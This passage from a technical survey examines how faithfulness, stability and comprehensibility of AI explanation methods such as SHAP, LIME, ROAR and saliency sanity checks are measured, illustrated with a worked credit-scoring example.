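
Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the attributions of 15 noisy copies of each image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

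The obvious objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose the lender's files record each delinquency twice, once from each of two credit bureaus, and the original model uses only the first record. A faithful explanation identifies that record. When ROAR deletes it, the new model learns from the second record and is just as accurate, so the explanation looks wrong.

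Hooker and colleagues concede that the models differ and that redundant features can hide a loss. But they argue that a fall in accuracy still very probably means the original model used the removed inputs, and that testing at several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden late drop in accuracy. The second argument is weak in the lender's case. A faithful explanation gives the unused record no credit, so ROAR would remove it last, when there is almost nothing else left to learn from anyway.

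*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised June 2026) has since cast doubt on the first part as well. Song, Cha and Seo blurred heatmaps before running ROAR on them. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the average score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. A blurred heatmap makes ROAR remove solid patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. In a test on photographs of birds, where the choice of what to remove did not depend on the model, removing half of each image as random pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing half as one random rectangle left it 28% accurate.

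This may account for part of the original ROAR ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others spread their removals over the image. Song and colleagues found that, across unblurred maps, blurriness alone explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed. An earlier hint came from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which found that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two rivals.

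Song and colleagues also prove that the problem is more fundamental than blur. In the proof's simplest form, the correct label is the first of two random bits, and a model is equally likely to rely on either bit. A faithful explanation names the bit the model uses, so removing that bit destroys the label only half the time. An explanation that always names the first bit, whatever the model does, destroys the label every time and gets a better score. ROAR measures where the data hold information about the label rather than what a given model uses.

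### More realistic replacements

Another fix keeps the original model and replaces the removed inputs with more realistic values. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) replaces each removed image patch with the same patch from a blurred copy, which stays closer to a real photograph than a black square would. In a table, one can draw the missing value from records that match on all the other fields.

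A realistic replacement value may restore the information that the test removed. If 80% of past applicants with a short history, high utilisation and several inquiries also had a delinquency, replacing the applicant's delinquency value with one drawn from their files restores the delinquency in 80% of draws. Her score then falls by an average of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, although the formula gives delinquency 3 points. The evaluator has to choose between replacement values that may create absurd files and realistic ones that may leave most of the feature's effect in place.

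ROAD, a variant of ROAR that Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the removal procedure so that the shape of the removed region reveals less about the image. Song and colleagues found that blurring still improved the scores in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) reports from earlier work that faithfulness scores shift with the replacement value and the order of removal. An evaluator can check for such effects by using the general formula from Shanklin and colleagues, which separates the removal rule from the formula that turns the model's outputs into a score, so that one can be varied while the other is held fixed. If a method keeps its rank when blurred squares replace black ones, the rank doesn't depend on the choice between them. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations so that they score well but misdescribe the model.

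### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) alter the model instead of the input in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If the lender replaced the 4, 3 and 2.5 in its formula with random numbers and the applicant's explanation stayed the same, the explanation could not have been about the formula. The first test replaces an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method fails if the heatmaps barely differ.

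Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions using one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that draws outlines without using a model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its maps, but once the top layers were random, the correlation between the maps' signed values and those of the original maps fell to about zero.

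The test became popular, but critics later found several faults in it. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that its result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a sensible map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. One task combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. It passed the test, as did the plain gradient, so the result gives no reason to prefer either method.

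Binder and colleagues object to the way the test measures change. They prove that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score, because noise correlates with nothing. They also point out that a network with random top layers is only partly a new model. If its lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no faithful explanation should credit the lake, either before or after the top layers are randomised. The test's ranking of methods also conflicts with that of another test, which covers parts of the image and tracks the output. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on randomisation but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the covering test. Five of the six critics helped to devise layer-wise relevance propagation, so they have a stake in this, but that doesn't affect the proof about noise. The covering test can't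 settle which ranking is right, because it gives the network strange inputs.

Recent work claims less for the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and reports that one method's maps hardly changed when the last three layers of a network were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Binder and colleagues would predict some similarity, but a correlation that high means the maps reveal almost nothing about how those layers turn shapes into a class. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of Earth-system models, finds that Integrated Gradients does fairly well on the test, contrary to its earlier reputation. A failure is therefore worth investigating for the model at hand, but a pass is weak evidence because noise also passes.

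### Consistency between metrics

Psychologists who design a questionnaire can't look up anyone's true personality either, so they check whether the results are at least consistent. Tomsett and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to faithfulness metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They check whether a metric ranks explanation methods the same way on different images, whether images that score high with one method also score high with another, and whether different metrics give the same method similar scores. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary of the finding, the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses the first two checks and treats such consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid metric.

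Consistency may not even be necessary for a metric to be trustworthy. The applicant's two most important factors are delinquency and inquiries according to Shapley values, and history and utilisation according to single-removal values. Keeping only the first pair lowers her score by 4, and keeping only the second lowers it by 5.5, so Shapley values do better on sufficiency. The order reverses for a second applicant, who has the same file but no delinquency. Her score is 6.5, and the lender refuses her too. Her top two factors by Shapley values are inquiries and either history or utilisation, and keeping only those lowers her score by 4. By single-removal values they are again history and utilisation, and keeping only those lowers it by 2.5. A consistency check would count this reversal against the metric, but neither calculation contains any noise. The ranking changes because the joint effect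 of history and utilisation makes up a larger part of the second applicant's score.

Barr and colleagues showed in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) that metrics also disagree on tabular data, the kind lenders use. MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced the same year, tests a metric without needing to know the correct explanation. The metric's scores should stay roughly the same after a minor disturbance and clearly change after a disruptive one. Both requirements are sensible, but a metric can meet them and still measure the wrong thing for the user's purpose.

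The disagreement persists in newer settings. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-or-fail faithfulness tests to explanations that language models write in words. On a set of commonsense questions, the two tests disagreed in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. For all four models, more explanations passed only the first test than passed only the second, so part of the disagreement is due to the second test being stricter. Strictness doesn't explain all of it, because 37 to 63 explanations per model passed only the second test.

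### Planted answers

A benchmark with a planted answer gives evaluators a more reliable check. For example, researchers have added artificial lesions to brain scans so that they know which region distinguishes the classes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) review and recommend such datasets in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, but warn that no benchmark covers every realistic setting. Failing one can rule out a method for a particular purpose, but passing gives the method only partial support.

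Planting a signal in the data also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The network may have learned some other cue, like the stand-in features C and D in the OpenXAI example. Yona and Greenfeld tried to prevent this by designing tasks where a network can reach high accuracy only by relying on the right object. Their espresso network was about 77% accurate, so some doubt remains about what it used.

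And the designer has to decide what counts as important. Many benchmarks plant features with a statistical association with the correct output. Haufe and colleagues show that a model can have good reason to use a feature with no such association. Let the quantity to predict be $Y$, let $X_2$ be an unrelated nuisance, and let the other feature be $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, and the nuisance cancels:

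$$X_1 + X_2 = (Y - X_2) + X_2 = Y$$

If $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 5, then $X_1$ is −4 and the model correctly returns 1. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes the model return −4. Statisticians call $X_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to correct the blood pressure reading.

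Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to suppressors. Removing a suppressor makes the prediction worse, so the usual faithfulness metrics score these explanations well. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a flaw in both the methods and the metrics. But if faithfulness means describing the model accurately, the metrics are right, because the formula contains $X_2$ and the output changes when $X_2$ alone changes. A doctor would still be mistaken to read "age mattered" as "older people get this disease more often", and a good faithfulness score doesn't support that reading.

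### What SHAP values can't establish

Some conclusions about the model itself are unsafe too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attribution methods that satisfy *completeness* and *linearity*, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature terms, each feature gets the attribution its own term would get alone.

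Suppose a lender scores applicants only on the share of their available credit they use, and higher scores are worse. The reference applicant uses 10% and scores 0, while the refused applicant uses 50% and scores 2. Under model A, the score rises steadily between them. Under model B, it climbs to 3 at 40%, then drops to 2 at 50% and 1 at 60%. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two applicants' scores, so it is 2 under both models. But paying down her cards a little would improve the refused applicant's score under model A and worsen it under model B, and she can't tell from the attribution which model the lender uses.

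The theorem makes this general. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two candidate behaviours of the model near the input, such as "rises with utilisation" and "falls with utilisation". Specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Then, for every possible decision rule,

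$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit. The result needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

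The theorem is about how little an attribution method that satisfies both requirements reveals of the model's behaviour near the input. Surveys sometimes overstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods are bound to disagree. This is wrong because SHAP satisfies both requirements.

It therefore undermines two common uses of SHAP: telling an applicant which way to change a feature, and concluding from an attribution near zero that the model ignores the feature. It does not affect the claim that the values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, which is true by construction, including under model B. It also does not apply to linear models or, as stated, to on-off factors like those in the four-factor example. Gradients are not covered either, and they correctly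 describe the effect of a small enough change. A lender could rule out model B by forcing the score never to fall as utilisation rises, but then the applicant could tell which way to change her utilisation from the constraint alone.

A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with ten neural networks for each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both uses in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

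*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring whole groups instead. In the four-factor example, that would mean reporting 4 points for history and utilisation together, without splitting them.

### Stating the goal first

Haufe and colleagues (revised April 2026) conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. They want developers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, design a method for it, and check it by proof and on data with known answers. They think work on secondary qualities such as robustness should come only after these steps.

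Shanklin and colleagues agree that the use has to come first, but they are more hopeful about the existing metrics, because a concrete setting can narrow the choice among them. If an auditor wants the pair of problems whose removal would lower the four-factor applicant's score the most, comprehensiveness is the right metric by definition. It ranks two pairs joint first, delinquency with history and delinquency with utilisation, each with a fall of 7. Sufficiency ranks the pairs differently, but this is no longer an objection, because it measures the effect of keeping only two factors, which the auditor didn't ask about.

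With a goal this precise, the auditor may also be able to skip the explanation method and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That many runs is a lot for one applicant but feasible for an audit sample, and the results could be used to check methods that need fewer runs.

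## What stability means and how it is measured

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with a model. Stability tests compare explanations with each other, which is easier because nobody has to know which one is right. Researchers differ on which changes should leave an explanation the same, so the word "stability" covers four separate properties:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the refused applicant might ask |
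|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The model and the method | Would a rounding error in my file have changed the reasons? |
| The method's random draws | The model and the input | Would I get the same reasons if you ran the program again? |
| The model, through retraining on similar data | The input, the method and roughly the accuracy | Would an equally good model have given the same reasons? |
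| The date, and with it the data and the model | The method | Will these reasons still hold next year? |

Researchers use overlapping names for these properties. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) lists authors who call the first property "stability" or "continuity" and the second "identity", "consistency" or "reliability", while another author uses "consistency" for comparisons between models. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) instead defines a rationale as stable if adding a few more features to it rarely changes the prediction. This definition concerns the model's output, so it is closer to sufficiency than to anything in the table.

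### A slightly different input

People use the explanation of one case to reason about similar cases, which only works if similar cases have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turn this into a number, the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, and the double bars give the length of the difference between two lists. One searches the inputs near $x$ for the $x'$ where the explanation changes most relative to its distance from $x$. Lower values mean more stability, but no set value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare pairs of real records instead.

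In one of their examples, an image classifier labelled two nearly identical photographs "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two gradient heatmaps were very different. In their tests, methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient-based ones. Part of LIME's instability may be noise from its random sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME before and after sorting numerical features into bins. It accounts for this noise by measuring a "seed-noise floor", the variation from the random draws alone.

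The estimate also does not account for changes in the model's output. Suppose the lender's formula counts utilisation as high at 80% or above, and the refused applicant is at exactly 80%. If she falls to 79%, $u$ switches from 1 to 0 and her score drops from 9.5 to 5.5. Her Shapley values for history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries go from (2, 2, 3, 2.5) to (0, 0, 3, 2.5). That change has length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, and her utilisation moved by 0.01, so the ratio is about 283. The explanation changed because the score did, but the high ratio makes the explanation look very unstable.

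Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. They propose three *relative stability* measures. All three start from the percentage change in each attribution and then divide by something different: the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in a neural network's internal representation of the input, or the change in the model's output. The output version is

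$$\text{relative output stability}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\bigl(|s(x)-s(x')|,\;\epsilon\bigr)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability.

To see what the division achieves, suppose another applicant with the same four problems goes from 90% utilisation to 89%. Her score stays at 9.5, but her lender estimates Shapley values by random sampling, and the estimates change from (2, 2, 3, 2.5) to (2.2, 1.8, 3, 2.5).

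| Case | Change in score | Local Lipschitz ratio | Relative to input | Relative to output (ϵ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation crosses 80%, exact values | 4 | 283 | 113 | 0.35 |
| Utilisation stays high, noisy values | 0 | 28 | 13 | 14 |

The correct explanation scores as far less stable than the noisy one on both measures that divide by the change in input. Dividing by the change in output reverses the ranking, because the noisy explanation changed even though the output did not.

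The relative measures also have gaps. They compare only inputs with the same predicted label. If the lender refuses scores above 6, crossing the line turns a refusal into an approval, so the measures exclude the most important change in the neighbourhood. (The table assumes a cut-off of 5, so both files are refused.) Percentage changes from zero are also undefined. At 79%, history and utilisation have attributions of 0, so their change to 2 cannot be expressed as a percentage.

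Agarwal and colleagues included the internal version of the measure because a network may reach the same label by different routes, which the output alone doesn't reveal. This version requires access to the network's internals. They tested seven methods on three datasets, including records of 1,000 German bank clients, using 50 altered copies of each of 100 inputs. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on average.

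SmoothGrad's advantage comes from the noise it adds. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad, and of a continuous variant of LIME, can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. With a largest gradient of 2, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this bound from 10 to 2. The largest gradient depends on the model, but $\sigma$ is a setting of the method, so anyone can make explanations more stable by increasing it. The explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and is less specific to this applicant.

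A measure designed for business data takes yet another approach. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, add 3% random noise to a customer's numerical features and weight each attribution's change by its rank, so that a shift in the top reason counts most. Their index, CIES, is

$$\text{CIES}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{mean of }\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|}{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i(x)|}\right)$$

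with weights $w_i$ proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 1 meaning perfect stability. For the applicant at 80%, the weights are 0.48 for delinquency, 0.24 for inquiries, and 0.16 and 0.12 for history and utilisation. The denominator is 2.6. About half the noisy copies of her file fall below the line, and each of those changes the weighted sum by 0.56, so her CIES is 1 − 0.28/2.6 ≈ 0.89. Văduva and colleagues mark scores above 0.8 as highly credible. The jump that gave a ratio of 283 passes comfortably here, because it affects her two lowest-ranked factors.

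On the German credit data, explanation stability differed across four models built from many decision trees. A random forest scored 0.973, CatBoost 0.969, LightGBM 0.930 and XGBoost 0.894. The Shapley values were exact, so the gaps must come from how the models behave near each applicant, not from sampling noise. The random forest had the most stable explanations but the lowest F1 score, a measure of how well a model finds the bad risks (0.489, against 0.604 for XGBoost), so stability was not tied to predictive performance. Adding synthetic examples of the rarer class, a common remedy for unbalanced data, changed the results on the credit data by less than 0.03, but it cut LightGBM's stability score from 0.936 to 0.700 on a set of employee records.

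Their claim that rank weighting separates models better than equal weighting has weaker support. The test they report shows that the two indices give different scores, but not that either is better.

### The same input, explained again

If the lender reruns its program on the same file with the same model, any difference in the explanation comes from the method. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices to measure this variation, each scored from 0 to 100.

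The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently repeated runs select the same features. It is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose three runs each select two features. The first two runs both select history and utilisation, and the third selects utilisation and delinquency. The first two runs share both features, and each shares one of its two with the third, so the VSI is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 67%.

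The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether the runs give a feature the same weight. It computes a 95% confidence interval for the feature's coefficient in every run and counts how many pairs of intervals overlap. This test is lenient because two correctly calculated 95% intervals of equal width for the same quantity overlap more than 99% of the time, whether they are narrow or wide. The CSI can therefore be high even when the coefficients vary a lot.

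Visani and colleagues tested both indices on 56,311 Italian loans, 3% of them bad, using a gradient-boosted model and ten runs of LIME per customer. With well-chosen settings, the runs consistently identified one good customer's credit bureau score and lack of missed instalments as the most important factors. When the kernel width and the penalty on large coefficients were poorly chosen, the explanation changed from run to run. Visani's team warns that consistent explanations don't necessarily match the model. Their follow-up, *OptiLIME* (2020), therefore searches for the most stable setting among those whose linear approximation still fits the model adequately.

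SHAP has the same problem whenever it relies on sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SHAP twice to explain why a neural network had rejected a German loan applicant with high confidence. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. The second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. SHAP filled in the "absent" features from a random sample of other people's records, so each run used a different set of reference profiles.

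How unstable the explanation looks depends on the measure. If estimation error changes the applicant's values for delinquency and inquiries from 3 and 2.5 to 2.7 and 2.8, the distance between the two lists is only 0.42, but the main reason given for her refusal has changed. Hwang and colleagues therefore also compare the top three features using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct ones. It is 0 if the two runs share all three features, 0.5 if they share two, 0.8 if they share one and 1 if they share none. For comparison, they calculate how far apart randomly perturbed explanations would be.

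On 45,000 records from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 49% of the comparisons between two runs for one neural network exceeded the threshold for the top three features. When measured by length, that share rounded to 0%. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. Explanations varied less on the German data, where 28% of comparisons exceeded the threshold for the top three and the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

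One remedy is to replace the random sample with cluster centres that summarise the data. Repeated runs then agree much better, but the explanations themselves change. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of them differed from the explanation based on all the training data by more than the yardstick, against 6% for random samples. Hwang and colleagues avoid calling this an error, since changing the background changes the target, but someone who wanted the original target would still usually get the wrong list.

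### Equally good models

Suppose that in the lender's past data, every applicant with a delinquency also had several recent inquiries, and vice versa. The data then show only that the two problems together add 5.5 to the log-odds. Training could produce the lender's formula or, just as well,

$$s' = 4hu + 2.5d + 3q$$

The two formulas give every past applicant the same score, and both give the refused applicant 9.5. Her exact Shapley values are (2, 2, 3, 2.5) under one formula and (2, 2, 2.5, 3) under the other. Each explanation is true of its own model, but the main reason for her refusal is either the delinquency or the inquiries, depending on which formula training happened to produce.

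*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that such differences between similar models can be very large, and proposes scoring dependent features as a group. In this example, delinquency and inquiries together score 5.5 under both formulas. The applicant no longer sees a separate score for each, but the data could not support that detail.

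Studies of retraining usually compare many models at once, and *sequential rank agreement* (SRA) is convenient for this. It is the variance of each feature's importance rank across the models, averaged over all features that rank in the top $d$ for any model. An SRA of zero means that the rankings agree. With the two formulas above and $d$ = 2, delinquency and inquiries each rank first once and second once, so each has a variance of 0.5 and the SRA is 0.5. The *coefficient of variation* uses the sizes of the importances instead of their ranks, dividing the standard deviation of each feature's importance by its mean and averaging over the features. It can exaggerate trivial changes. A feature whose importance moves between 0.01 and 0.03 adds more than five times as much to the average as one that moves between 2.5 and 3.

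Defaults are rare in most loan books. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) used data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and found that LIME and SHAP both became less stable as defaults became rarer. They found similar results on two public credit datasets.

*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended this to models trained on the financial cost of errors as well as on whether predictions are correct. Training counts a missed default as a loss of 75% of the loan, and a refused good customer as the lost revenue, adjusted for the expected result of lending to someone else. Averaged over four datasets, a cost-sensitive XGBoost cut the expected cost by 55% compared with assigning every applicant the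 average default rate, while the ordinary version cut it by 29%.

One study of loan-default prediction tested four kinds of model, each in an ordinary and a cost-sensitive version. The researchers resampled the training data to default rates between 1% and 30%. At each rate, they trained every model 25 times and explained its predictions for 300 test applicants. The cost-sensitive models had significantly less stable explanations, especially where defaults were rare, plausibly because a few large loans dominate the cost and the explanations therefore depend heavily on which of those loans are in the sample.

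Each round drew new training data and also reran SHAP and LIME, so the scores mix the effect of retraining with the methods' own noise. The size of the training set also stayed fixed while the default rate fell. The smallest dataset has 1,000 loans, about 700 of them used for training, so a 1% default rate leaves about seven defaulters, and models trained on different groups of seven will differ whatever method explains them.

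Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck, in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, a 2025 conference abstract from KU Leuven, propose a standard comparison that includes SRA and the coefficient of variation. They conclude that predictive performance alone does not make a model reliable. This fits the other studies, but the abstract gives no figures.

### The same reasons a year later

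*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that lenders also retrain routinely because the world changes, for example in response to a recession or to new habits among borrowers. Suppose the applicant learns that lower utilisation would have got her the loan. She spends six months paying down her cards and reaches 5.5, but by then the lender has lowered its cut-off from 6 to 5 and refuses her again, even though the explanation was true of the old rule. The same paper discusses a proposal that lenders should honour the earlier promise in such cases, which would protect the applicant but not make the explanation more stable.

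Attributions can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose the lender compares refused applicants with the average of its recent approvals, all of whom score 0. At first, none of the approved applicants has high utilisation, and the refused applicant's Shapley values are (2, 2, 3, 2.5). A year later, half of the approved applicants have high utilisation but none of the other problems, and her values become (3, 1, 3, 2.5), although her file and score are the same. A lender that wants to compare reasons across years therefore has to keep the reference fixed, or at least record it.

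### When two methods disagree

All four properties concern a single method, but different methods also give contradictory explanations, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's group compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

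Such disagreement between methods does not show that either is unstable. The refused applicant's Shapley values and her single-removal values, (4, 4, 3, 2.5), have a rank correlation of −0.78, yet both lists are exact and are the same on every run. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a real example from the German credit data, where LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP variants but was the most stable of the methods tested. Averaging the methods would give a smoother list with no clear meaning.

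### Does a faithful explanation have to be stable?

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, define stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs. They call it a prerequisite of faithfulness because an explanation that isn't adequately stable is unlikely to match the model's internal state. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, say instead that stability and faithfulness can conflict when the model's own decision is unstable.

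The applicant at the 80% line is a counterexample to the prerequisite. Her score falls by 4 when her utilisation falls by 0.01, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong on at least one side of the line. For attributions that add up to the gap between her score and the reference's, the smallest possible change follows from arithmetic. Her four values must lose 4 points in total. The change is shortest if each loses 1, which gives a length of 2 and a ratio of 200. With $n$ features and a fixed reference,

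$$\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}\;\ge\;\frac{|s(x)-s(x')|}{\sqrt{n}\,\|x-x'\|}$$

The model limits how stable any method of this kind can be. Thresholds like the one in her case are common, since decision trees consist of them and the models in most of these credit studies combine hundreds of trees, but a single threshold seldom changes the score by so much.

An explanation method is easy to make perfectly stable if it doesn't have to be faithful. A lender could send every applicant the same four numbers. The Lipschitz ratio would be 0 and the numbers would survive reruns and retraining, but they would contain no information about any applicant's file. Blurring also gains stability by giving up faithfulness, though less of it. Averaging the applicant's values from the two sides of the line gives (1, 1, 3, 2.5) on both, which adds up to 7.5, a score she never has. It would also hide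 the most useful fact in her case, that with a cut-off of 6 she is one percentage point of utilisation away from a loan.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a reason to want explanations that are steadier than the model. Someone debugging the model needs to see every quirk, but someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind it should see only what holds across similar cases. The distinction is sound. Hardly anyone believes that the odds of default fall by a factor of 55 between 80% and 79% utilisation, so the jump is a feature of the formula, not of borrowers. An explanation that leaves out the jump may describe credit risk better, but it is a worse account of why this lender refused this applicant.

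Pinto and Paquette's argument is stronger for reruns, where neither the model nor the input changes. If the chosen specification has only one right answer and two runs return attributions a distance $D$ apart, at least one run is off by $D/2$ or more. The argument doesn't hold if there is more than one right answer. For example, a program that alternates between the applicant's two true counterfactual explanations is unstable but faithful. When explanations differ between nearby inputs, it is best to check whether the model's score changed as well. If it didn't, and there is no other reason for the model to treat the two files differently, the explanation is suspect.

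### Finding the source after retraining

A lender that retrains its model and gets different reasons for the same loan application can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. It should first rerun the explanation method on the old model. If the reasons change between runs, the cause is the method itself or too few samples. Using more samples or an exact calculation will help, but fixing the random seed won't, because the program will just repeat the same arbitrary draw.

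If the explanations are exact, the next step is to compare the applicant's scores under the old and new models. If the score fell from 9.5 to 6.5 because the new sample contained different defaulters, the model is unstable and the explanations correctly reflect that. The remedy is more data or a simpler model, because a steadier explanation method would only hide the problem.

In the remaining case, that of the two formulas, the scores agree but the reasons differ. No one could detect a mistake in the method or the model from the data. The lender can group the features that the data can't separate, or choose between the models on other grounds, such as which one relies on information that applicants can check and correct.

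Hwang and colleagues tested these sources separately by varying the random seed for training and the seed for SHAP's background sample. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did on small datasets such as the German one, but less on larger ones such as Give Me Some Credit. For a lender with a large loan book, much of the instability in its explanations may therefore come from the explanation software, which the lender can fix without changing the model.

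## What comprehensibility means and how it is tested with people

Comprehensibility depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. The refused applicant's Shapley values (2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries) are very useful to a credit modeller but of little use to the applicant unless she knows what log-odds are and which approved profile the lender compared her with.

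### Understanding for a reader and a task

An explanation is comprehensible only if its intended audience can use it correctly, and correct use depends on the task. An applicant wants to know what to change, an auditor wants to know whether the model uses something it shouldn't, and a fraud analyst wants to know whether to believe a particular score. An explanation that suits one of them may be useless to another, so anyone claiming that an explanation is comprehensible needs to specify the reader and the task. Liao and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, how correctly and quickly people understand an explanation.

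An explanation can be implausible but very easy to understand, such as "The model rated you a good risk because you are exactly 38." Pinto and Paquette's claim that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility, their word for comprehensibility, therefore seems too strong. They also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model, and only someone who had understood the explanation could use it that way.

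Satisfaction and trust are attitudes that people can hold without understanding an explanation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested explanations with 20 users of a tool for building models without programming. The users completed at least 80% of each type of task. Novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, although they were no better placed than the experts to judge accuracy. The experts were more critical, especially about completeness. Understanding should sometimes reduce trust, for example when an explanation reveals that a model relies on a data-entry error.

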